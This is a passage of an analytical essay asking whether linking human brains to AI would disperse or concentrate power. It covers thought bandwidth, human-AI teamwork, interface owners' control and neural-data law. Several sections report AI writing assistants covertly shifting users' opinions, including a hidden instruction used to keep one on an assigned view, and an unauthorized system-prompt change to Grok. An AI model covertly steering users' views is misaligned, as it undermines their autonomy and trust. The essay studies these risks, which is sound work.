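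Linking a fifth of adults would still not be mass merger. Those left out would include young children and people who refused, couldn't afford a link, lived under governments that banned links, or couldn't safely have the surgery. They might do well if the linked fifth defended them, just as most people benefit from courts and newspapers they never use. But they would then depend on the goodwill of people far more capable than they were, which merging everyone was meant to prevent.

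Governments could get more people linked by making brain implants compulsory, though Musk didn't propose that. A government that could force implants on the four-fifths who didn't want them would already have the kind of power over people that he hoped merging would prevent.

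## Whether a linked AI would act on its user's will

Musk thought that people type and talk too slowly to direct a very capable AI, and that a fast enough link would make the AI serve its user. If a fast link would not do that, linking everyone in time would not be enough to disperse power, because the AIs might not be working for their users.

### What it means to extend someone's will

An AI extends a person's will if it does what the person would endorse, does it because the person wants it, and would do something else if the person wanted something else. Suppose Maria asks her AI to arrange a trip and it books the train, which she likes. If the AI books trains for everyone because its maker earns a commission on them, she got what she wanted by luck. To tell whether the AI acted on her will, one can ask what it would have booked if she had preferred to fly.

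An AI could also pass that test by changing what Maria wants. If a month of its small suggestions had put her off flying, booking the train would match her wishes. So "endorse" has to mean that she would still approve of the booking if she knew how she came to want it. Influence alone doesn't disqualify an AI, because friends and books influence people all the time, and people mostly don't mind when they notice.

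Whether an AI acts on its user's will is a separate question from how fast the two can communicate. An honest executor carries out the wishes of someone who can no longer communicate, and a client with an instant line to a crooked broker may only lose money faster.

The feeling that an action is one's own, which psychologists call the sense of agency, is also separate from whether the action follows one's will. In 2019 Frederic Gilbert and colleagues published interviews with six people whose implants warned them of coming epileptic seizures. Some felt more in control of their lives, but the researchers also heard of severe distress and a sense of lost control. These feelings matter a great deal to patients. Matt Angle of the implant company Paradromics argues, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, that handing most of a movement to an AI copilot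 takes agency away from people, because they want to drive and not be passengers. But a robot arm that brings a paralyzed man his beer exactly when he asks for it is carrying out his will even if he feels like a passenger, and he could also feel in charge of an arm that was ignoring him.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second. Meister, a neuroscientist at Caltech, told The Transmitter that the measure is "how many binary decisions you can make in a second".

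The calculation counts how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the result, such as how hard a typist hits a key. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, which gives 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when copying random letters.

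Slow fingers could explain that, so Zheng and Meister also looked at how fast people take in information before they move. In one sport, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. The cube has about 43 quintillion possible arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits. A recent record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. These competitors spend roughly as long looking as turning, which suggests that their hands aren't what limits them. The record for memorizing a shuffled deck of cards works out at about 18 bits per second.

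The estimates range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, with reading at 28 to 45, so "ten" is a rough figure. The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits per second.

Zheng and Meister define the "Musk illusion" as the belief that one's inner life is far richer than anything one can express in real time. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and they say he could just use a telephone instead. Neuralink's cursor record is already within the range of 10 to 12 bits per second that they give for the best performance in laboratory movement tasks.

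### What critics accept and dispute

The main scientific objection concerns movements people make without thinking. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of the body, which carries most of a person's information (discussed in Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*). Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Directing an AI is mostly a conscious task, so the objection does little to help Musk's case.

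Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) also estimated a low limit in a laboratory study of decisions, *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*. They varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. From the accuracy of the answers, they estimated that the mental processes for selecting and prioritizing information handle only 3 to 4 bits per second. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador said that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit on conscious thought.

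Angle has a commercial interest in fast implants, but he accepts that decisions are slow. He defends detailed recording because even a short message can be hard to read, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to capture the few characters on a license plate. He also wants implants to restore rich experience, since few people would swap their eyesight for a spoken description. Both are good reasons to build better implants, but neither implies that a person could give orders much faster.

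A more serious gap is that every measurement so far comes from people using ordinary bodies and interfaces. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that people could have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that no one has measured. Jiang doubts that it would be orders of magnitude faster than behavior, because the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain pace. Only experiments with much better implants could settle the question.

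### Supervising a faster AI

An AI that wrote 100 words a second while running someone's business would produce 360,000 words in an hour. Its user would need about 25 hours to read them at 238 words a minute, which Xie and Alanwar give as the usual speed for reading nonfiction. A link that put the words into the brain ten times faster wouldn't help if the user still needed that long to understand them, and comprehension already suffers when people read faster than normal.

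The user can still steer the AI, since ten bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024, and a choice made in one second can redirect a month of the AI's work. But at these speeds, the AI itself or another AI has to draw up the options and summarize what has happened. If it does so honestly, a keyboard may be all the user needs. A faster link would not fix a list that leaves out the option the user would have wanted.

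The best argument for an implant is that it could read signals the user doesn't have to compose. Brains react to errors, prepare actions and register likes and dislikes before a person says anything. An AI that picked up those signals could correct itself at every step, which is roughly what Buterin hoped millisecond feedback would allow.

Jiang objects that a signal from someone's brain isn't yet a decision. A word may be active in the brain as one of several candidates, and people prepare actions and then cancel them. An AI that acted on the first detectable signal would sometimes send an angry reply that its user was about to cancel. If it waited for the user to confirm, it could act only as fast as the user decides. The man with ALS in Card's study took time to correct his speech implant's sentences, but the corrections ensured that they matched what he meant.

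As a middle course, an AI could act at once on small matters that are easy to undo, such as the wording of a draft, and ask about the rest. That would make the link useful, but the AI would still have to wait for the user on the decisions that matter most for power, such as whether to sign, pay, vote or fight.

### Influence in the other direction

An AI that helps someone express a view can also change that view. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without AI help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is good (for 508 people) or bad (for 491).

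People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for social media, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Both assistants also shifted people's attitudes by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect by the usual conventions. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Even among people who disagreed with their assistant, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

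The larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in March 2026 and covered 2,582 people in two experiments, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants moved almost half a point toward the AI's position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of its suggestions. Suggestions that appeared as people wrote influenced them more than the same material read as fixed text. Warning participants about the bias, before or afterwards, made no difference.

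Other experiments have found that warnings can work. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT openly tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, and it was less persuasive when people had heard that it was biased against their party. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and took on less of its bias if researchers had warned them about its mistakes. In both experiments the AI was plainly separate from the person and offered an argument or an answer, so people had something to be wary of, whereas autocomplete puts its suggestions into the user's own sentence.

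Musk wanted the AI to feel like part of the user ("it's you"), which is much closer to autocomplete than to a debate with a chatbot. If people are less guarded toward ideas that seem to be their own, closer coupling could make an AI more influential and its influence harder to notice. Nobody has tested this with an implant. The writing experiments show that people can feel they are expressing their own views while an AI is changing those views. But they used deliberately slanted assistants and tested opinions soon afterwards, so they don't measure how long the change lasts or how strongly an ordinary assistant would sway anyone.

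### People and AI deciding together

If a linked person could judge when to follow the AI and when to overrule it, the pair should do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

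It mattered a great deal who was better to begin with. When the human was, the pair outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was, adding the human made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the pooled studies show the pattern:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

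Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same team has since built a system in which AI agents find new studies of generative AI and update the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports that it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 26, 2026. Human-AI pairs still did better than people alone, by 0.53, and still did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few researchers also tested the AI by itself.

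One exception is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), in which people answered 55.5% of questions correctly alone and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. Those who gained most questioned the AI actively and checked its errors. Practice may help too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found tentative evidence of better results when participants were told whether their answers were right, which most of the experiments had not done. People who lived with an AI for years would have far more chance to learn its weaknesses, although the AI would also keep changing.

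Human judgment has tended to make results worse when AI outperforms people. This is a problem for Musk's argument, because he expects AI to far exceed people, and it supports Wiblin's warning that competition would push people to drop the human part. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when an AI is more accurate than a person, the person can improve simply by always following it, and asks why a human should take part at all, ethical and legal reasons aside. An advocate of merging can answer that people need to stay involved to keep power, but they may then have to accept worse results.

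These experiments tested accuracy, though, and the researchers had already set the goal. A bird's species doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Someone could leave identifying birds, and much else, entirely to an AI and still choose what to use it for. In the 2026 analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, so dividing the work this way may do little harm to the results.

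However, goals and methods are hard to separate. A tenant who tells an AI to get the best deal from a landlord hasn't said how rude the AI may be or how much risk of losing the apartment is acceptable. The AI fills these gaps according to the dispositions its developer trained into it.

### One model behind a hundred million assistants

A hundred million people could each have a personal AI that knows their history and follows only their instructions, with all of the AIs running on the same model. If they asked their AIs about a new law before a vote, the model's way of weighing the arguments might make each person one percentage point more likely to support it. No one would notice such a small nudge, but the law would gain about a million supporters.

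If each AI had instead formed its dispositions separately, and each leaned one point for or against the law at random, the leanings would almost cancel out. The typical net shift would be 0.01 times the square root of 100 million, or about 100 people. With five models serving 20 million people each, and each model leaning at random, the typical shift would still be about 450,000. Competition among a handful of suppliers therefore removes only a little over half of the effect, and less if they all train on similar data and lean the same way.

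An assumed effect of one point is modest compared with the ten-point difference in Jakesch's survey, though that difference came from an assistant built to be one-sided. People also talk to one another and read the news, which would weaken the effect, or spread it if their friends all use the same model. Mor Naaman, who worked on both writing studies, told Science News that flipping an election might take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania.

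Early signs suggest that a shared model makes people more alike. Xie and Alanwar review research showing that words ChatGPT favors became abruptly more common in people's spontaneous speech within two years of its release. They also cite findings that training models to be helpful and safe narrows the range of their concepts, and that no model matched the diversity of a human population.

If nobody chose the model's bias in how it fills gaps in users' instructions, the bias is a shared error and doesn't give anyone power. But whoever trains the model can choose that bias, and can then influence a hundred million people without breaking into any private link or making any AI disobey an instruction. Even if each AI did nearly everything its user asked, power would still be concentrated with whoever decides how the model fills those gaps.

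### Choosing the AI's values

A supporter of merging can reply that personal AIs needn't share values just because they share a model. Erler and Müller describe proposals for a moral adviser that would start from its user's stated values and work out what they imply. Another design would question users as Socrates did, to help them reason better for themselves. If a libertarian and a socialist each had an adviser of the first kind, they should get opposite advice about the same tax, and the model's own leanings would matter only where the user's values gave no answer.

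When people in Jakesch's pilot tests argued firmly against the view assigned to the assistant, GPT-3 began to follow their view instead. The researchers had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep the assistant to its assigned view. So a model may well adapt to its user by default, but whoever runs it can override that without the user seeing it.

Stated values also need interpreting. Two people who both put "family first" may disagree about whether to move abroad for a better job, and a shared model might give them both the same advice. One direct test of the last part of the definition is to ask an AI the same question many times, changing only the user's values, and see whether its advice changes as it should. Outsiders could run this test on a chatbot today, but an implant would be harder to test because the user's "instructions" would include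 brain signals that no one else could easily reproduce.

The law could also require loyalty. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) want AI that interprets brain signals to owe its users the duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that a lawyer owes a client. They would build those duties into the system, partly through a "guardian" model, and back them with legislation and oversight. They think this is necessary because users can't see how such a system reads their signals, and it might steer a user's choice before the user is aware of making one. Their proposal could make a linked AI much more trustworthy, but the loyalty would come from training, law and inspection, all of which could apply equally to an AI on a phone.

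### The extended mind

Musk's "it's you" has philosophical support in "The Extended Mind" (1998), in which Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a mind can extend beyond the skull. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

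For Clark and Chalmers, an object must meet certain conditions to count as part of a person's mind. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it says without checking. He also wrote the entries because he accepted them at the time, though they were less sure that this condition was necessary. An AI that a person relied on in the same way for years could arguably be part of that person's mind.

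If Clark and Chalmers are right that a mind can extend into external objects, a linked AI shouldn't be dismissed as a mere tool. They also suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person, which would strengthen the case for treating the loss of a linked AI as an injury. Their argument doesn't favor implants over other devices, however. Otto, the man in their example, uses a paper notebook as his memory, so a phone could qualify too.

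Being part of someone's mind also doesn't put a thing under that person's control. If Otto's neighbor changes the address in the notebook, Otto will walk to the wrong street as confidently as if he remembered the way. The neighbor can misdirect him because Otto trusts the notebook, and that same trust makes it part of his mind. An AI that someone else trains and updates is like a notebook that the neighbor helps write every day and that Otto can no longer check against his own memory.

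## The power of those who own the interface

Otto's neighbor can misdirect him by writing in his notebook. The company or state that owns a person's link to an AI is in the neighbor's position, because it makes the link, updates it and can switch it off. Critics of merger argue that linking everyone would move power to this owner instead of dispersing it. How serious that is depends on what an owner could do, and implants, phones and chatbots already provide examples.

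### Choosing which AI answers

In late October 2026, Neuralink's engineers held a three-day hackathon and built a prototype that starts an agent based on Grok, the AI of another Musk company. The user silently says "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, and the agent does the task on the computer by itself. Neuralink wrote on X that the engineers had tested the prototype successfully with one trial participant (Гоменюк, 2026, *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok*). The company calls this an early demonstration of how people will work with AI directly through brain interfaces (Губайловский, *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*).

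A hackathon prototype is far from a product, and it doesn't show that Neuralink intends to shut out other AIs. The same participant phoned his wife on an iPhone and wrote text in ordinary apps. But while a cursor works with any program on the screen, a command that opens an AI assistant has to open a particular one, and somebody chooses which. Most people keep the default. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, according to documents from the US antitrust case against Google, even though users can change the setting.

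Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* raised a related worry about an earlier Neuralink participant, Bradford Smith, who cannot speak and had used Grok to help him answer people online. Musk controlled the implant company, the AI and the social network X, and Futurism asked whether Musk could be influencing Smith's answers. There is no evidence that he was, but outsiders could not easily tell which words were Smith's and which were Grok's. The implant did give Smith a great deal of freedom, and he uses it to edit his own videos on a MacBook.

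Merge Labs has similar ties to OpenAI. Its $252 million in funding came from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the video-game executive Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory. OpenAI reportedly invested the most. *Sam Altman's Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* (Bowden, 2026) calls the investment "circular" because Altman runs OpenAI and co-founded Merge. OpenAI describes him as a co-founder "in a personal capacity". OpenAI didn't disclose how much it invested, but TechInformed puts Merge's value at roughly $850 million, so even the full $252 million would have bought at most about 30% of the company.

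OpenAI's influence may come more from software than from its shares in Merge. It plans to work with Merge on AI models, and it expects brain interfaces to benefit from "AI operating systems that can interpret intent". A company that supplied such a system would decide what a user's brain signals meant before any other program received them. If OpenAI supplied it, a user's request to a rival's AI would have to go through OpenAI's software first.

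### Changing the AI by update

An interface owner can change a linked AI without touching the implant. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions it receives with every question. People noticed within hours because the answers were public and bizarre. An owner who wanted influence would presumably make a smaller change, and in a private link only the user could notice it.

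The US government has argued in court that this kind of influence is dangerous. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

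The majority's reasoning in the September ruling applies to any vendor that keeps influence over a model after selling its use, however good its intentions. If the Pentagon cannot safely rely on a model that its vendor can still influence, a person with that model linked to their brain has more reason to worry, because the Pentagon has its own engineers and can take its business elsewhere. The ruling doesn't settle whether Anthropic would ever tamper with a customer's model. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, made under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

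### Prices and tiers

Guido Girardi, a former Chilean senator, bought a brain-reading headset from the American company Emotiv and used it with a free license. Emotiv stored his brain recordings on its servers, and he couldn't export them unless he paid for a better license.

An owner could set tiers for the AI as well as for the data. A landlord's lawyer might pay for a model that runs for an hour on each letter, while the tenant gets one that answers at once and shows advertisements. Both would be augmented, but Musk's argument requires augmented people to be similar enough in strength to restrain one another, and the company setting the tiers would largely decide how similar they were. It could also sell the top tier to only a few buyers.

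### Suspending the service

Second Sight Medical Products made the Argus II, an eye implant that let blind people see patches of light and dark. The company began phasing it out in 2019 and then nearly collapsed for lack of money, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, which draws on an IEEE Spectrum investigation. More than 350 people worldwide had received the implant. One of them phoned the company and learned that its staff had just lost their jobs and that he would not get his upgrades.

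Barbara Campbell's implant had already failed by then. Science Friday reports that she was changing trains in New York when it beeped three times and shut down, and she lost her artificial sight. Because the company no longer supported the device, a broken wire could permanently end the artificial sight of anyone still using one. An implant that no longer works can still interfere with an MRI scan, and removing it may be painful or expensive.

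Second Sight abandoned its users because it was short of money, not to control them. The case is strong evidence that a company that owns an interface can take away part of someone's senses without hacking anything, though it is weak evidence about tyranny. A financially sound company could do the same on purpose. If the implant connected to a cloud AI, the company could cut off access to the AI without disabling the implant.

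### Collecting neural data

Users of Neuralink's speech implant used to press a button to start and stop the decoding. The system Neuralink showed with the Grok prototype detects from neural activity when someone wants to speak and switches the decoder on or off automatically. This is an improvement for people who can barely move, but it requires the device to monitor the user's brain all the time to detect when to start.

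Today's implants pick up attempts to speak or move, so whoever owns the interface could learn which messages a user began and abandoned, but not what the user privately thinks of the government. An interface that also read reactions, as supporters of merger hope it will, would show its owner which price made a customer flinch or which speech made a citizen angry. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (2024), a report by the advocacy group the Neurorights Foundation, examined the policies of 30 companies that sell neurotechnology to consumers and found that 29 appeared to have access to their customers' neural data with no meaningful limits.

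Recordings also strengthen the company that has them. Neuralink has used its participants' recordings to improve its decoders, and a new company has no such recordings. Each user therefore helps the owner stay ahead of competitors that might have discouraged it from abusing its power.

### Writing to the brain

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever for a pulse of current in certain parts of the brain. If an implant could make one choice feel slightly better than another, its owner could steer a person without inserting a finished thought into their head, and the person could still believe they were choosing freely.

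Doctors have seen brain stimulation affect patients' motives as a side effect. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a 2025 review of research on removing implants, cites reports that deep brain stimulation may have made a patient lose interest in a former preoccupation, and that some such changes led to mania. Nobody has shown that a company could use stimulation to produce a chosen belief or vote, but the hardware may become more capable. Shapiro told Core Memory that ultrasound, which Merge wants to use for reading the brain, could also alter brain activity.

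### Refusing rival software

For most of the iPhone's history, users could ordinarily install apps only from Apple's own store. Apple began allowing other stores in the European Union in 2024, after a law there required it. An interface owner could likewise decide which programs receive brain signals, and could block a better AI or one that helped users inspect the implant.

A company that controls an implant would have a much better excuse than Apple for refusing software. A badly written program that controls stimulation might cause a seizure, and a malicious one could do worse, so a responsible company has to refuse some programs. Regulators and users would have trouble telling whether a refusal protects the brain or the business, particularly if only the company understands the device.

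### Why an implant is harder to leave than a phone

Changing brain implants is harder than changing phones. A person may need one operation to remove the old device and another to implant the new one, with the usual risks of infection and bleeding. Electrodes deep in the brain can also leave scars that weaken the signals. The new system then has to learn the user's neural activity, and until it does, the user has to manage without an ability they depend on.

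Even upgrading to a newer implant from the same company is hard. Vance points out that Arbaugh, by getting Neuralink's first implant, was by definition getting the worst one it would ever make. Someone who buys the first version of a phone can replace it in a shop after a year or two, but replacing an implant requires surgery.

Switching costs set a rough limit on how much more an owner can charge than its rivals. Suppose changing implants costs $60,000, including surgery and lost work, and the new one would last ten years. The current owner could charge almost $6,000 a year more than an equally good rival before users would save money by switching. If changing phones costs $600 and the new phone lasts three years, the limit is $200 a year. These figures are invented and leave out fear of surgery, which would raise the limit for implants. An owner could also make its AI a good deal more biased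 or intrusive than a rival's before users would have surgery to switch.

Economists would reply that companies compete hardest before the customer is locked in. A maker that expects ten years of high fees from an implant can afford to sell it cheaply, as printer companies do when they expect to sell ink. The low initial price may leave the customer no poorer overall, but it doesn't give them any power over an update nine years after surgery.

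Some users also come to regard the device as part of themselves. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman who had had severe epilepsy since she was three, barely left the house before her implant, according to Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*. In a trial run by the company NeuroVista, she received a device that warned her of seizures. The first warning came at the hairdresser, and she had time to get home and into bed, according to downes.ca's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* NeuroVista later ran out of money, and she had to give the device up. Accounts differ on whether surgeons removed it against her will or with her agreement. Both could be true in a sense, since she had little reason to refuse once nobody would maintain it.

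The ethicist Marcello Ienca and his colleagues wrote that the company had created a new person, and that when the device was removed at the end of the clinical trial, "that person was terminated". *Embodiment and Estrangement*, a 2019 interview study by Gilbert and colleagues, helps explain this strong language. A woman identified as Patient 6 said the device was like an alien at first and then "it became me". Another participant had nearly the opposite experience. *Narrative Devices* notes that the study found a changed sense of self in only two of its six interviewees, so attachment this deep may be uncommon.

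*Consent in flux* (2026) distinguishes an implant that remains a tool, which a person could give up much as they would a broken keyboard, from one that the user has come to experience as part of the body. A shift from the first to the second undermines the agreement the user signed. A patient agrees to the company's terms while the device is still a tool to them. By the time they have to live with those terms, or with losing the device, they may value it in a way they couldn't have foreseen.

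### Competing suppliers and open standards

No company controls brain interfaces yet. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) lists 31 companies with $4.32 billion in total funding, and Neuralink has $1.24 billion of it, or 29%. Science Corporation raised $400 million in November at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Max Hodak’s brain-computer interface for ‘form vision’ raises $400m*). Precision Neuroscience had raised $250 million two months earlier (Dina, 2026, *'The brain can recover'*). With this many rivals, people choosing an implant could favor a company that promised them a free choice of AI.

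But most of their bargaining power would end with the operation. Competition also causes some brain implant makers to fail, and their products remain in people's heads. Sometimes another company takes over the technology. Science bought the technology for its sight-restoring chip, Prima, in 2024 from Pixium Vision, an insolvent French company. Users of Second Sight's Argus II were less fortunate.

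Open standards would let users replace part of the system without surgery. If companies published their signal formats, a user could keep one firm's electrodes and choose another firm's decoder and a third firm's AI. Apple took a step in this direction in 2025 with a protocol that lets a brain implant control Apple devices as a mouse or keyboard would, and Synchron was the first to adopt it. But Apple controls the protocol, and it helps people switch apps, not the decoder that interprets their brain signals.

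Opening up the decoder would be harder. A regulator that has judged an implant and its software safe together may want new tests before anyone combines the implant with someone else's software. Companies would also have to share what they have learned from thousands of hours of recordings, which is among their most valuable assets. A government could require companies to open their decoders, as governments have required phone companies to let customers keep their numbers, but decoding activity in the cortex is much more complicated than transferring a phone number.

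### Running the AI on one's own hardware

Buterin advises people to run AI models on their own machines. Doing so removes several of an owner's powers, because nobody else can change or suspend a downloaded model. A person with an implant and an open-weight model at home would be far better protected than one whose implant connects to a company's cloud.

The implant itself would still run the maker's software. If that software interprets the user's signals, the maker can alter the instructions before they reach the loyal AI at home, or send copies elsewhere. The user could refuse all updates, but would then miss the ones that fix security holes, which is risky for a device with a wireless connection to the brain. A better arrangement would let independent experts inspect each update and let the user reject it or go back to the previous version. Most users would have to trust the experts,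 but they could at least choose ones who didn't work for the maker.

Home hardware also limits users to smaller models, so anyone who wants the best AI in their head has to accept that someone else owns it.

### A legal duty of loyalty, and a right to support

Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany's proposal for fiduciary AI would forbid some of what an owner could otherwise do. A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or trustee, whom the law requires to put another person's interests first. Companies usually protect themselves with terms of service that customers accept without reading, but a fiduciary can't escape its basic duty so easily. Courts can also make a disloyal fiduciary hand over its profits. If an AI booked a train because its maker earned a hidden commission, the user would only have to prove the conflict of interest, not that the train was a bad choice.

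The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized an earlier version of this idea, aimed at social media companies, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors already owe a duty to the company and its shareholders, and that a company funded by ads profits from doing things its users might not want. A duty of loyalty could leave that business model unchanged and give the company a better reputation than it deserved. A company that funded its implant through subscriptions would have less of this conflict, but it would still gain from making users dependent.

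The duty would also be hard to enforce. A client who suspects a lawyer can show the file to another lawyer, but someone whose AI works partly on brain signals may have no file to show, and may no longer be inclined to suspect the AI. The duty would work better if the law also made companies keep records that an outside auditor could test. Even then, a court might take years to act, which is acceptable in a dispute over a commission on train tickets but too slow to stop a coup.

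A right to continued support addresses the risk that a company abandons its users. It could require the company, before the first operation, to set aside money for repairs and removals, and to deposit its designs and code with a trustee who would release them to another firm if the company failed. Supporting 350 people for ten years at, say, $20,000 each per year would cost $70 million, less than a fifth of what Science raised in November. The money wouldn't guarantee that anyone still knew how to make the parts, but it would have given Argus II users a better chance of continued support.

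The right would not limit the power of an owner that stays in business, because a company that must keep an implant running for 30 years can also update it throughout that time.

### Neural-data law

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information from it. Girardi, who had campaigned for the amendment as a senator, then sued Emotiv over his headset. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled unanimously for him. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The judges also held that a company needs a person's specific consent before using their brain data for research, even if their name has been removed.

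The ruling shows that a court can make a foreign company give up brain data. But it concerned one man who knew the law unusually well, and deleting a file doesn't necessarily remove what a company's models have already learned from it.

In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025, with Connecticut's change taking effect in July 2026. The protections differ widely. Colorado generally requires a company to get consent before processing such data, but covers biological data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. California leaves it to people to limit how a company uses their neural data. California's law also excludes anything a company infers from other kinds of data, such as a guess about someone's mood from their typing.

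There is no equivalent federal law. The MIND Act, which three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data and recommend rules. The bill itself wouldn't give anyone new rights, and it will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in January 2027. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and warns against using the technology to monitor workers.

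All these measures mainly govern information that leaves the brain. A company could obey them all and still choose the user's AI, change it overnight or double the price. Data laws make some manipulation harder, because an owner that can't study a user's reactions will be worse at exploiting them, but they offer much less protection against signals sent into the brain.

### When a state controls the link

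A government could own the interface. It would then have all of a company's powers as well as control of the police, and its citizens would have no competing provider to switch to. A person can leave a company by having an operation, but may have to leave the country to escape a state.

More often, a government would give orders to a private owner. In 2017 Apple removed censorship-evading apps from its Chinese store because Chinese law required it. In 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data that customers had stored with it, and in response Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption to new users in Britain. Apple disliked both demands, but it had built a system that let it carry them out for millions of people, so a government needed to pressure only one company.

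Governments can also put pressure on AI companies. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted to limit what the state could do with its model, and the state penalized it. A company able to impose such limits can protect a person with a linked AI from a government with bad aims, but it is a danger to that person if its own aims are bad. Taking away the company's influence wouldn't necessarily give it to the user, because the government might take control instead.

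Supporters of merger can fairly answer that courts have long treated the body as more private than a phone. Judges who allow the police to search a device might balk at letting them alter a brain, and voters with implants would have a strong reason to elect people who also opposed this. This is a good argument in a country with independent courts and real elections, but elsewhere the ruler decides how much protection a duty of loyalty, a right to support or a law on neural data provides.

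Software that users run and inspect themselves depends less on the goodwill of a company or a court. But a government can ban such software too, and an implant is hard to hide from an X-ray.

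## Compute and capital against augmented minds

Even if interface owners were honest, augmented people would not necessarily be equal. Two people could have the same implant and equally loyal AIs, while one can afford a few minutes of computing a day and the other runs a data center. Merging would disperse power between them only if the quality of a person's mind mattered more than the machines and money behind it. OpenAI's founders seem to have doubted that it did, since by 2017 they wanted an overwhelming hardware advantage.

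### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if one can do the other's job. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel use the example of hammers and hands. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, but hands become more valuable when hammers are plentiful. Tractors and horses were substitutes, so cheap tractors did not raise the price of plow horses.

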